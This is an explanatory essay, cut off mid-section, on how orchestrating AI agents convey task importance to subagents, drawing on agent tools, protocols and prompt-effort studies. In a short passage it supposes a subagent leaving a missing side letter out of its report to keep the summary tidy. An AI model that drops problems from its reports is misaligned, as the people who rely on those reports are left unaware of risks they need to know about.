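# Passing priority information down chains of delegating AI agents

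## What does it mean to tell a subagent how much its task matters?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search or a code editor. When a job is large, one agent often splits it into subtasks and hands them to other agents. The agent that splits the job is the orchestrator, and any agent that receives a subtask is a subagent. Each handoff between agents is a hop. The delegating agent describes the subtask in a text called the brief.

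Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that the real value of delegating to a subagent is keeping material out of the orchestrator's context, rather than gaining speed. The context is the text that the model has before it as it works, and every extra passage there competes for attention. A subagent usually starts with a fresh context, so it sees neither the user's request nor the discussion that produced its subtask. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, a subagent loads some standing material, such as the project's instruction files, but the parent agent itself passes down only a single prompt string. Nous Research describes the same design in *Subagent Delegation*, a page of its Hermes Agent manual, under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing". *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, describes the interface between orchestrator and subagent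 as "fundamentally a prompt".

A subagent can know why its task exists only if somebody writes the reason down. *Brief a subagent like a stranger*, a practitioner's guide to Claude Code, makes this point and lists the reason for the task among the things a subagent must reconstruct from the prompt.

One exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, including the reasons. However, the inherited text may contain conclusions that the parent has since abandoned, and *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found that full inheritance harmed some smaller models. In Claude Code, a fork also cannot start another fork, so the agent at the second hop starts from a brief again.

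### The supplier contract

Suppose a user must decide by Friday whether to sign a supplier contract, and will sign only if their company can leave within a year at little cost. The user explains this to the orchestrator and uploads the files. The orchestrator gives the contract review to agent B. B divides the review into parts and sends agent C a one-line instruction to find and summarise the termination clause.

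C treats this as a routine lookup. It searches for the word "termination", finds clause 14, correctly reports that either side may end the contract on ninety days' notice, and stops.

A second version of C's brief adds that the client will sign only if it can leave within a year at little cost. This gives C a reason to read clause 14 to the end, where it finds that the right to terminate is "subject to Schedule 3". C opens Schedule 3 and finds that a customer who leaves in the first two years must pay for the rest of its minimum order. The schedule also mentions a side letter that is not among the files, and C puts that gap at the top of its report. The user, who would have signed after the first report, goes back to the supplier after reading this one.

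C ought to behave this way when it has the extra sentence. Few experiments directly test whether current models' behavior differs this much.

### Importance and urgency

Importance here means how much the original goal suffers if the subagent does the subtask badly or not at all. Urgency means how quickly a result loses value with delay. Priority information is anything a delegating agent conveys about either. The search for the termination clause is important on Monday, and by Thursday night it is also urgent. If the supplier also wants a delivery address within the hour, that request is urgent but of little importance.

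Engineers of real-time computer systems have a precise way to separate a task's urgency from its importance. In *Utility Accrual Real-Time Scheduling for Multiprocessor Embedded Systems*, Cho, Ravindran and Jensen (2009) describe each task by a time/utility function U(t), the value of completing the task at time t. For a task with a plain deadline d, U(t) equals a fixed value u up to d and zero afterwards. Here d represents the task's urgency and u its importance, so a deadline alone doesn't specify how important the task is.

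A subtask can also matter a great deal to the task directly above it (local importance) but much less to the goal at the top of the chain (global importance). The difference can grow as work passes down. Priority information may weaken or disappear when one agent delegates to another (loss), or the stated priority may rise without any rise in real importance (inflation).

### Two things that importance is not

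People who design agent systems pay much more attention to a task's difficulty than to its importance, and it is easy to use one as a proxy for the other. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two. It defines complexity as the difficulty inherent in the task, and criticality as "the measure of the task's importance" together with the severity of the consequences of failure. Criticality is very nearly importance in the sense used here.

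C's search is easy but critical, so a system that allocates effort by difficulty may give it too little. Hermes Agent has an optional feature that lets the delegating model pick a model for each subtask from a menu. In Nous Research's sample menu, a cheap, quick model handles "lookups, summaries, simple edits" and a slow, careful one handles hard debugging and design work. An operator can write other descriptions, but with these, the search for the termination clause would go to the cheap model.

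Research on how hard agents should work has the same slant. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) deals with agents that turn a keyword replacement into a small audit, and examines a remedy in which the agent starts with a minimal plan and widens its search only if that fails. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) concludes that models cannot yet select the right effort from a task description, and proposes that agents spend extra computation only when they run into difficulty. Both are sensible ways to reduce waste, but neither would help C, because its keyword search succeeds at once and the result doesn't look like a failure.

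The other source of confusion is rank. A language model receives instructions from several places (the developer, the user, the output of a tool, another agent) and needs a rule for when they conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such a rule, a chain of command in which each instruction has an authority level and the higher level prevails. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this level instruction privilege and base it on how much the system trusts the instruction's source.

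The literature often uses "priority" for an instruction's rank too, but rank depends on who gave the instruction, while importance depends on what happens if the work goes wrong. A user's wish for British spelling outranks anything B asks of C, yet the decision to sign does not depend on spelling. Rank also matters only when two instructions conflict. "Find the termination clause" conflicts with nothing, so even a perfect system of ranks would give C no information about how much the task matters. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, only the order of the privilege values counts, and the size of the gap between them is meaningless by design. For importance, most of the useful information is in the size of the gap, since a task that matters slightly more than another and one that matters a hundred times more call for different amounts of work.

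Studies of rank are still relevant because they test whether models act on explicit labels. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege. Even the best models, from early 2026, passed fewer than half, and changing the format of the labels lowered some models' scores by more than 8 percent. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that when an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 configuration usually failed to follow the earlier one. These studies don't measure importance, but they suggest caution about assuming that a model will act on a number attached to a task.

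### What the information can change

Take C at the moment when it has found clause 14 and could either stop or make another pass through the contract. Let p be the chance that another pass changes the answer, L the loss to the original goal if the present answer is wrong in that way, and c the cost of the pass. Another pass is worth making when

p × L > c.

Say p is 5 percent and the pass costs 50 cents. If the clause is going into an index of old contracts, where an error costs perhaps $5, the expected gain is 25 cents and C should stop. If an error commits the company to $40,000 of unwanted stock, the expected gain is $2,000. These figures are invented, but in general C can estimate p from the document and c from its own tools, while L is not in the document. OpenAI notes that even an assistant talking directly with a user rarely knows the user's full situation or how its answer will be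 used, and C is two delegations further from the user.

How long to work, how much to check, and when to stop all depend on that inequality. An agent can work longer without checking more, for example by polishing its summary. Checking would mean searching again under "exit" and "cancellation" and reading the schedules. B also has to decide how closely to inspect what C returns. Tomašev and colleagues argue that critical tasks may justify accurate oversight that takes more resources, while routine ones can do with less, though they offer this as a design principle, not an experimental finding.

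The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief state the success criteria and when to stop and report uncertainty. A good stopping rule can partly replace a statement of importance. If B writes "follow every cross-reference before you answer", C will reach Schedule 3 even without knowing why the task matters. However, the rule covers only what B foresaw, which did not include the side letter.

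A model facing higher stakes doesn't necessarily think for longer. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), models decided how to allocate tasks between people and AI. Of the 10 models whose reasoning tokens (units of text that a model generates while working towards an answer) the researchers could count, 9 used fewer when the stakes were high than when they were low. The analysis was exploratory, and making allocation decisions is similar to, but not the same as, being a subagent told that its task matters. Using fewer tokens also doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision.

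A task's importance also affects when a subagent should ask a question or report a problem. In Claude Code, a subagent that is not a fork has no tool for asking the user a question, so C can at most message another agent or raise the matter in its final report. Hermes Agent instructs each subagent to include any issues it encountered, but reports can still omit them. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, found that critical information such as a failed retrieval can disappear between the research agent and the orchestrator unless someone communicates it explicitly. A missing side letter is a failure of this kind, but an agent doing a routine lookup could see it as a minor gap and omit it to keep the summary tidy.

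Tomašev and colleagues worry about a more general version of this. They borrow from organisation theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. If that zone is wide, a small misunderstanding can pass from A to B to C because each agent passes it on without questioning it. They want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to challenge the delegator or call in a human. But an agent that challenges everything is useless, and ambiguity alone is a poor guide to which challenges are worth the interruption, so C would also need some idea of the stakes.

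That leaves the order of work and what to sacrifice. The order may depend on something simpler than importance. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), the orchestrator is instructed to separate tasks that block its next step from side tasks that can run in parallel. This sorts tasks by dependency rather than importance, since a trivial task can block a vital one. When there is time for everything, importance may not matter at all. Cho and colleagues point out that on a single processor, if all the deadlines can be met, taking the earliest deadline first will meet them.

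A task's importance affects the schedule when there is too much to do. Suppose B has an hour and decides to do two jobs itself. Formatting a price table takes 30 minutes, is due in 30, and is worth 15 units to the user. Finding the termination clause takes 40 minutes, is due in 60, and is worth 100. If B goes by deadlines, it makes the table first, has only 30 minutes left for the 40-minute search, and ends with 15 units. The algorithm of Cho and colleagues instead discards the job with the lowest value per unit of remaining work. The table is worth 15/30, or 0.5 units a minute, and the clause 100/40, or 2.5, so B drops the table and ends with 100 units.

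Under this rule, a short job can go ahead of a longer, more important one if it offers a better return. The rule comes from systems such as radar trackers, where engineers write down the value of each task beforehand. B has only the deadlines to go by unless the orchestrator tells it the value of each task, in numbers or in words.

### Four ways to convey importance

The delegating agent can use a priority field, a labelled slot in the message or task record that holds a value such as "high". Some systems, including the one in *AOrchestra* (2026), have slots for the instruction, context, model and tools but none for priority. The delegating agent can also state the task's importance in ordinary prose in the brief, as in the added sentence about the client's condition for signing. It can signal importance indirectly through a choice such as a stronger model, a higher effort setting or a larger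 budget, from which the subagent might infer that the task matters. If it conveys nothing, C has only the wording of the task to go on, and "find the termination clause" reads like a lookup.

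## What do today's agent systems tell a subagent about importance?

In today's agent systems, what a subagent learns about a task's importance depends almost entirely on the brief. The delegating model writes the brief in a free-text field, and the better systems advise it on what to include. Priority fields exist mostly in task trackers and queues, where they determine which task starts first. It is often unclear whether the agent doing the work sees the task's priority.

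### The advice in Claude Code

In Claude Code, an agent delegates by calling a tool named Agent, which has a long description of how to use it. *Agent System Prompt*, an unofficial web page, reproduces this description from Claude Code's spring 2026 source code. In it, Anthropic tells the delegating model to treat a new subagent like a smart colleague who has just walked into the room and who "doesn't understand why this task matters". The model should explain what it is trying to accomplish and why, describe what it has already learned or ruled out, and say enough about the surrounding problem for the subagent to make judgment calls. Anthropic warns that terse, command-style prompts "produce shallow, generic work".

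This is very direct, but explaining why a task exists is different from explaining how much depends on it, and the worked example in the same text does only the first. In the example, an agent is about to add a required column to a database table with 50 million rows, and it asks a separate reviewer whether the change is safe. The agent names the file, describes the table, says that it has already checked one risk and wants independent verification, and asks what specifically would break. The brief is good, and it helps the reviewer judge how likely an error is. But the reviewer can't tell from it whether the table serves paying customers or sits in a test copy that will soon be deleted, so it has to guess how much harm an error would do.

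Another piece of Anthropic's advice could work against the supplier's customer. For an investigation, the delegating model should hand over the question, because prescribed steps become useless if the premise is wrong. For a lookup, it should hand over the exact command. B therefore has to decide which kind of task it has, and "find the termination clause" looks like a lookup. If B treats it as one, the advice gives some support for sending C only the one-line instruction. The better reading is surely that B should explain the reason in both cases, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

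Besides the brief, the options in the text are a label of three to five words, a name, the type of subagent, the model, whether to work in an isolated copy of the code, and whether to run in the background. None of them sets a priority. The background option comes closest to indicating urgency, since the delegating agent should wait for a result only when it can't proceed without it. But that choice reflects the delegating agent's own schedule, and Anthropic doesn't ask it to tell the subagent whether it is waiting. According to the text, a subagent's outputs "should generally be trusted", with no exception for tasks where an error would be serious.

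Anthropic's official documentation, *Create custom subagents*, doesn't repeat the line about why the task matters and describes only a delegation message that "summarizes the task". The wording of the tool description may have changed since the spring. Even if it hasn't, the model may not follow its advice every time it delegates.

Even when a user names a particular subagent by typing @ and its name, the whole message goes to the main agent, which then writes the subagent's prompt. If the user types "be careful with this one, I sign on Friday", the subagent learns about the Friday signing only if the main agent includes it in that prompt.

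The parent agent can still explain why a task matters after it has sent the brief. In Claude Code, an agent can message a subagent it launched while the subagent is working, and the subagent treats the messages as normal task direction. Nous Research's Hermes Agent has a similar feature, and if a message arrives too late, the system returns it to the parent with a note that it wasn't delivered. So if the user mentions the one-year condition halfway through the review, B can still tell C. But B has to realise that the condition is relevant to C's work, and an agent that saw no reason to mention the stakes at the start may not see one later.

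### Text that every subagent reads

Some text reaches subagents without any agent rewriting it. In Claude Code, this includes the project's instruction files, named CLAUDE.md, which most subagents load. A user could write there that the whole review is meant to decide whether to sign, and that the cost of leaving within a year will determine the decision. A subagent two or three levels down would then read the same words as the first subagent.

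Anthropic makes an exception for Explore and Plan, two built-in subagents that skip these files to keep research fast and cheap. Explore handles searches, so if B gave it the clause search, the sentence would not reach it. Anthropic justifies this by saying that the main conversation still has the files when it reads the results, so most rules don't need to reach the subagent, and a user can restate the few that do. That works for a formatting rule, because the main agent can reformat a report afterwards. It works less well for a reason that changes where the subagent looks, because B cannot apply the one-year condition to a schedule that C never opened.

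When Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard, an operator can also append a passage to every subagent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). The passage reaches subagents of subagents too, but not forks. Claude Code lets subagents nest three layers deep by default, so one statement of the top-level goal could reach all three layers word for word. The drawback is that every subagent gets the same statement, so the agent that finds the termination clause and the agent that formats the price table both read that exit costs matter. Each has to work out its task's global importance, meaning how much the task contributes to the top-level goal, without seeing the rest of the plan.

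### Briefs in other systems

Anthropic's own research product has more specific requirements for what to tell a subagent. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts subagents to carry out parts of it. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic's engineers settled on these four items after short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led subagents to misread the task or repeat each other's searches. Importance isn't one of the four. However, the prompt that Anthropic published for the lead agent also asks for background on the user's question and on how the subagent should contribute to the plan, so a research subagent may well learn what its findings are for.

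The engineers also gave the lead agent rules for how much effort to spend. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research gets more than 10 subagents. These rules are based on difficulty, so the question of whether the client can leave cheaply would get one agent and a handful of calls, however much depended on the answer.

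Hermes Agent splits the brief into a goal and a context. Nous Research gives developers a bad example, in which the goal is just "Fix the error", and a good one that names the file, the line, the error message, the function that causes it and the version of Python. A subagent that received the second version could start work at once, but it wouldn't know whether the bug was stopping every customer from logging in or affecting a script that nobody runs. The other examples on the page also give details of the task but not its importance. A security review lists the files and the kinds of flaw to look for, and a research task lists the aspects to focus on. An orchestrator could put a reason in the context field, which accepts any text, but someone who learned from these examples would think that context means facts needed to do the work.

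Hermes also lets the delegating agent require an answer in a fixed format, which can make leaving out the reason for a task more harmful. Suppose B asks C for only the clause number and the notice period. C is then instructed to return only those values, without prose, so even if it notices the reference to a missing side letter, it has no proper place to report it. Nous Research recommends forgiving formats, in which the delegating agent requires only the fields it will read. An optional field for open problems would solve this case.

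### Forks

A fork doesn't need to be told the reasons if they are in the conversation it copies. In Claude Code, it also costs less than a fresh subagent that needs the same background, because the system can reuse work it has already done on the shared text. Because a fork already has the background, Anthropic reverses its advice and says the prompt should be a directive that sets out what to do and what is out of scope.

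Anthropic's example starts with a user who asks what is left to do before some software can ship. The main agent forks itself with an instruction to check for uncommitted changes, missing tests and a few other things, and to report in under 200 words. For a fresh subagent, this would be the kind of terse command that Anthropic warns about. But the fork has the user's question in its context, which shows that the list will be used to decide whether to ship.

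However, a fork starts with only the information its parent has. Suppose the orchestrator gives B the contract review in a brief that omits the one-year condition, and B then forks to search for the termination clause. The fork inherits B's full context, but forking can't recover a condition that B never received. The inherited history also has no weights showing how much each item matters. If the user raised ten concerns about the supplier in an hour of discussion, the fork still has to work out which of them its directive serves.

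Hermes's /review command falls between a fork and a fresh start. It launches an independent reviewer with a copy of the last 10 messages between user and agent, leaving out tool output. The reviewer receives the reason for the work if it came up recently. In the supplier case, the user explained the condition at the start, so after a long session the reviewer would probably get the contract summary without the condition that makes it matter.

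### Fields in the protocols

In Anthropic's sample definition of a code-reviewing subagent, the subagent sorts its findings into critical issues, warnings and suggestions. It reports these priority labels to the agent that gave it the work. It is much rarer for the delegating agent to attach a priority label to the task it hands down.

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for agents from different vendors to work together, has no priority field in its requests, messages or tasks. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a request to another agent consists of a message, some configuration and metadata. Google Cloud's reference page *Message* lists the message's fields as identifiers, the sender's role, the content, metadata and a list of extensions. The task that the receiving agent creates has an identifier, a link to its conversation, a status, outputs, a history and more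 metadata, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Clients can filter their task lists by conversation, status or time of last update, and the protocol requires the most recently updated tasks to come first.

The metadata can hold any keys and values, so a sender can always add "priority": "high". But the receiver may belong to another company and doesn't have to look for that key. If it does look, it can't tell whether the sender marks one task in a hundred as high or nearly all of them. Two vendors could fix this by agreeing on an A2A protocol extension that defines a priority scale. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that the card can list the extensions the agent supports. Each vendor could therefore check that the other's agent supports the scale before relying on it.

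Agreement on meaning matters more in A2A than inside a single product, because one of the protocol's principles is that agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. C, running inside Claude Code, might read the project files and infer something about the work's purpose, but a contract-review agent at another firm has only what the client sends it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools and data, uses the word "priority" in two places. One is a rating for data. A server that supplies documents can annotate each one with a priority from 0 (optional) to 1 (effectively required). If a file server marked the supplier contract as 1, C would read the contract, as it was going to do anyway, but would still lack the information that the client's decision depends on clause 14.

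The other use comes up when a server asks the client to run a language model for it. The server can rate the importance of low cost, speed and intelligence, again from 0 to 1, and the client takes these ratings into account when it chooses a model. An intelligence priority of 0.9 is a request for a capable model, but it doesn't show whether the reason is that the task is important or that it is hard. The ratings are also only advice to the client, which needn't pass them on to the chosen model.

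### Fields in task trackers

Explicit priority fields appear in task trackers. Beads, an issue tracker for coding agents that Steve Yegge released in 2025, gives each task a priority from 0 (critical problems such as security holes, lost data and broken builds) to 4 (ideas that can wait). An agent looking for work asks Beads for a list of unblocked tasks, which includes their priorities. An agent that chooses its own task from this list can therefore compare its priority with the others. If an orchestrator chooses the task and writes a brief, the brief may omit the priority.

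Hermes Agent shows the same split inside one product. Its delegation tool takes a goal and a context, but no documented priority. Nous Research's *Kanban* also describes a task board for longer jobs, where each task is a card that can have a numerical priority. A program called the dispatcher checks the board every 60 seconds by default and starts worker agents on the cards that are ready, in order of priority and then oldest first.

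The priority number therefore affects the order in which cards are worked on, but it may not affect how a worker does the work. A worker begins by calling a tool that shows it the card. According to Nous Research, the tool returns the title, the body, earlier attempts, results from the cards this one depends on, comments, and a prepared summary of the context. Priority isn't on that list. The summary might include it, but Nous Research doesn't specify. The dashboard does show a priority badge on every card to the person watching the board.

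Nous Research's *Kanban tutorial* includes a priority-2 card for testing a login system, whose body lists four cases to cover, among them a wrong password and an expired token. If the worker sees only the body, the priority helps determine when it starts but can't influence how hard it tries to break the login. Even a worker that saw the 2 would struggle to interpret it, because workers can't see the other cards, as Nous Research warns in another context, and so it wouldn't know whether those were all 2s as well.

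A card's priority number affects its place in the queue but not how the work is done, even in a feature called goal mode. Normally a worker makes one attempt at a card. In goal mode, a second model judges the output after every turn, and the worker continues until the output passes or the turns run out, with a default limit of 20. Importance should affect when a worker stops, but the second model judges the output against the card's title and body, which it treats as acceptance criteria. To get extra care for an important card, an orchestrator has to ask for it in the body, for example by requiring the worker to follow every cross-reference.

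People and agents can also add comments to a card, and a worker reads the whole thread when it starts. A comment such as "the client is signing on Friday based on this" would reach the worker intact. So even in a system with a priority field, writing in prose is the reliable way to tell the worker how important a task is.

### Why indirect signals are hard to read

A stronger model, a higher effort setting (which controls how much the model reasons before answering), a larger budget or extra agents can improve the result even if the subagent isn't told why it received them. The subagent could infer how important its task is from one of these settings only if it could see the setting, knew the alternatives, and had reason to think the setting was chosen because of the task's importance.

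A subagent may not be able to see the settings it runs under. Anthropic's list of what a new subagent's context contains at the start includes neither the effort level nor the limit on turns. It does include some details of the environment, which may or may not name the model. The user, by contrast, can look up both the model and any effort level set for a subagent with a single command. When a routing plugin chooses a subagent's model, effort and speed tier, Hermes reports what the subagent ran on, but it attaches this report to the result, which the parent reads after the work is done.

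A subagent's model depends on many things that have nothing to do with its task. In Claude Code, the delegating agent can pick a model for a particular call. If it doesn't, the model comes from the subagent's definition file, then from a setting on the user's machine, then from whichever agent started the subagent. A company's list of permitted models or an outage can override the choice. When the main conversation runs on Fable, one of Anthropic's models, the Explore subagent runs on either Opus or Fable depending on how the user connects to the service. Because of inheritance, C's model can also reflect a choice somebody made for B. If B runs on Haiku, a cheaper model, then by default so does any subagent that B starts, even when the user's main conversation is on Opus.

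Cost usually drives the choice anyway. Nous Research recommends a strong model for the agent that plans and an inexpensive one for all the agents it delegates to, on the grounds that the planning takes the most judgment and the subagents use most of the tokens. Under Hermes's default settings the operator fixes one model for every subagent in a batch, and the delegating agent can't change it for a single task. If C could see that it was running on a cheap model, what should it conclude? Seeing the cheap model is evidence of low importance only if

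P(cheap model | unimportant task) > P(cheap model | important task).

When the operator has put every subagent on the cheap model, the probability that C gets that model is 1 whether its task is important or minor, so C should learn nothing about the task's importance from the model it runs on. A subagent that took its cheap model as a sign of a minor task would be making a mistake, which would be expensive in the supplier case.

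Effort settings have the same weakness. In Claude Code, a subagent's effort level can come from its definition or from the user's session. According to Anthropic, the delegating agent sets the level for a single call only when the user has asked for a specific one. That setting does convey something about what the user wants, though the subagent may not be able to see it.

Budgets are mostly uniform, and subagents tend to get information about them late. Hermes gives every subagent 250 turns by default, under a global setting that the delegating agent can't change for a single task. Nous Research suggests lowering it for large numbers of simple tasks and raising it for long investigations, so this advice is also based on the kind of work. Workers on the Hermes task board get a notice when they have used about 90 percent of their turns, but ordinary subagents get one only if the operator turns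 it on. If this is an agent's first notice of its budget, it comes too late to help the agent decide how thoroughly to begin.

The number of agents is no easier to interpret. An orchestrator might put five agents on one question because the answer matters, or because the question splits neatly into five. In Claude Code, a subagent that can send messages may receive a list of the other named agents in the session. The list covers only agents that existed and had names when the subagent started, and it doesn't include their tasks, so C couldn't tell whether they were checking its clause or formatting tables.

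One setting does reach the subagent by design. When the main agent in Claude Code calls Explore, it specifies a thoroughness level of quick, medium or very thorough. This comes close to a priority field, and a "very thorough" search might well have led C to Schedule 3. But Anthropic describes "quick" as the level for targeted lookups and "very thorough" as the level for comprehensive analysis, so the level depends on the type of search, and a search for a single important clause would most naturally get "quick". The level also covers only how hard to look, not what to look for. A very thorough search for the word "termination" could find every instance in the contract and still miss a fee listed in the schedule as a "minimum order adjustment".

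### What developers and researchers ask of the delegating agent

Google DeepMind's framework is the most explicit proposal to treat importance as an attribute of a task. Tomašev and colleagues list criticality among the properties that a delegating agent should assess, alongside others such as uncertainty, cost, verifiability and reversibility. Reversibility overlaps with importance, since a mistake that is easy to undo does less harm to the original goal.

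Tomašev and colleagues use criticality mainly to help the delegator decide on oversight, and an agent could follow this advice and still send the one-line brief. B would recognise that the clause search is critical, give C the bare instruction, and then inspect C's report closely, perhaps opening the contract and finding Schedule 3 itself. This would protect the user, but B would repeat much of the search it had delegated. Tomašev and colleagues also list clarity of intent as an element of good delegation, which leaves room for telling the subagent what is at stake but doesn't require the delegator to pass its assessment of criticality down the chain.

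AI companies' guidelines for model behavior are less helpful here. Besides its chain of command, OpenAI's Model Spec covers which sub-goals an agent may pursue, what side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. C could respect all these limits without learning what the clause is for.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should by default treat the agents it works with as colleagues, which includes briefing them properly, and that it should write clear instructions for them. It doesn't specify whether a proper briefing covers the stakes. Claude Code's tool description supplies some of that detail, but only for that product. When a Claude model delegates through Hermes or another company's software, it still has the general duty to brief its colleagues properly, but whether it is also reminded to explain why the task matters depends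 on who wrote the tool.

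## Does a model work differently when it is told that a task matters?

Current models tend to write better when a prompt stresses that the task matters and demands a good result. Similar wording has made little difference, on average, on exam questions. In nearly all of these experiments, a researcher gives one task to one model, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a subagent responds to a brief from another agent.

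Telling a model that a task matters could make it put in more effort, by writing, reasoning or searching for longer. It could improve the result, which more effort doesn't always do. Or it could improve the allocation of effort, so that the model does more on important work and less on the rest. Delegation mostly needs better allocation. Suppose again that the clause search is worth 100 units to the user and the price table 15, and that one more pass over either job would raise its value by a tenth. An extra pass on both adds 11.5 units, while an extra pass on the clause search alone adds 10 units at half the cost. If every subagent is told that its task is vital and works harder as a result, the user pays for two extra passes and gains only 1.5 units more than from the clause search pass alone.

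### An exhortation to do well

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the clearest test so far. They gave seven models four kinds of writing task: essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and Chinese-to-English translations. Every prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would pay for a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one ended with a passage about the importance of the competition and the need to perform well.

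Three other models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then compared the two texts. These judges saw the task but not the extra passage or the sponsor's offer. They assessed each pair in both orders, in case a judge favoured whichever text came first, and could declare a tie. The majority decided, and Zhou and Ackerman left ties out of the count.

The texts written after the exhortation won 76.8 percent of the decided comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The effect was statistically clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The win rate was highest for essays, at 84.0 percent, and close to 81 percent for grant abstracts and postmortems. For translation it was only 61.8 percent, and three of the seven models showed no clear effect. A translator has to stick to the source text, which probably leaves less room for improvement than an essay does.

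A win rate shows how often one text beat the other, but not by how much. The exhortation also made the texts longer, by an average of 17 words for essays, 14 for grant abstracts and 66 for postmortems, and the judges tended to prefer the longer text. Some of the improvement could therefore be padding, but length doesn't explain all of it. When Zhou and Ackerman had another model compare samples of the texts on specific qualities and adjusted the results for length, the essays still had deeper arguments, and the postmortems had more concrete action items and a better analysis of how the failure came to light.

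So there is evidence of both more effort and better results. But none of the four tasks required the model to look anything up, so the experiment doesn't test whether C would open Schedule 3. Zhou and Ackerman also switched off the models' reasoning modes for this comparison, so it can't show whether urging a model makes it think for longer. In the study of work allocation described earlier, most models reasoned less when the stakes were high.

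The exhortation also combined a statement of importance ("this matters") with an instruction ("you must do well"), and a model could ignore the first and obey the second. Research on coding has the same problem. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) uses a pressure prompt that combines an order, a warning that someone will review the work, a threat of bad consequences and a demand for the highest possible standard. If a prompt like that changes the code, it is hard to tell which part caused the change.

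Another of Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons suggests that the demand for quality may account for much of the effect. They ended one prompt by telling the model that it was "world-class" at the task, and the other by telling it that it was "skilled". The "world-class" texts won 61.2 percent of the time, although neither description was about the task's importance.

### Offering outcomes that the models prefer

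Zhou and Ackerman mainly asked whether models write better when success would bring about something they prefer. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas, saving 1,000 people of a given religion, or enacting a particular policy. From these choices they estimated a utility score for each outcome. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the model is to choose the higher-scoring outcome. The scores correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had set aside for testing.

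They then repeated the writing competition without the exhortation. In one prompt of each pair, the sponsor offered to fund an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other an outcome from the bottom third. The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations showed a clear effect. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie. Neither a wider gap in utility nor turning on reasoning for the essays reliably helped. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 percent when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5 percent when offered a dispreferred one and 57.3 percent when offered nothing.

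Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's stated preferences needn't act as incentives. Telling a model "If your essay wins, the sponsor will fund this" lets it know what depends on the quality of its work, which is quite close to telling it that the task matters. The models ranked the outcomes sensibly by size, almost always preferring to save more members of a given group rather than fewer, but they wrote equally well for large and small stakes. A subagent might likewise understand that $40,000 depends on its answer and still do the same work as it would for $5.

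The extra sentence in C's brief could still be useful. In the experiment, the stakes had nothing to do with the content of the work. Knowing that a winning essay will save pandas doesn't help a model decide what to write, and the models had instructions to focus solely on the topic. But C can learn from the client's condition which facts in the contract could change the decision, and it could use that information even if stakes had no effect on how hard it tried. A reason for the task may therefore help where a bare statement of its importance does not, though this experiment didn't compare the two.

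The prospect of funding something harmful did affect the models' writing. Their texts won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. Zhou and Ackerman found no effect when the models preferred the outcome, but that may not hold for agents. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that in an agentic task leading to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money.

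### Encouragement and discouragement

It seems easier to make a model do worse than to make it do better. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short prefixes in front of 1,305 varied tasks and gave the tasks to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Eight of the prefixes were meant to motivate, for example by promising a $1,000 reward, threatening punishment or appealing to a purpose. The other two presented the task as meaningless or futile. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 7 on seven scales, one of which was effort and engagement.

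Both discouraging prefixes reduced effort, overall performance and answer length. The motivating prefixes had mixed effects across models, and the gains showed up more in effort than in overall performance. The threat of losing money worked better than the promise of gaining it in every model except Llama.

The measures of effort and performance overlap. GPT-4o inferred effort from the finished answer, and its ratings of effort and task quality were highly correlated (0.81). The effort rating was also one of the seven that made up the overall performance score. Answer length is a more independent measure of effort, and the threat of losing money consistently increased it, but a longer answer may not reflect more effort.

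The futility prefix told the model that there was "no point in trying hard", so some of the drop may come from the model doing as it was told. The meaninglessness prefix is closer to what happens in delegation, since an orchestrator could describe a minor task as one that doesn't matter much. If today's models respond to such descriptions as these older ones did, low priority ratings could change their behavior more reliably than high ones. That would save effort if the rating were right, but if B had marked the clause search as minor, C would have been even less likely to open the schedule.

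### Why exam questions give a different answer

The idea that emotional language improves a model's work became popular with EmotionPrompt, a technique introduced in *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). The technique adds an emotional sentence to an ordinary prompt. Even in that paper, the results depended on the task and the sentence. On some tasks, most pairs of emotional sentences beat the average single sentence, but on two of the seven tasks compared, most pairs did worse.

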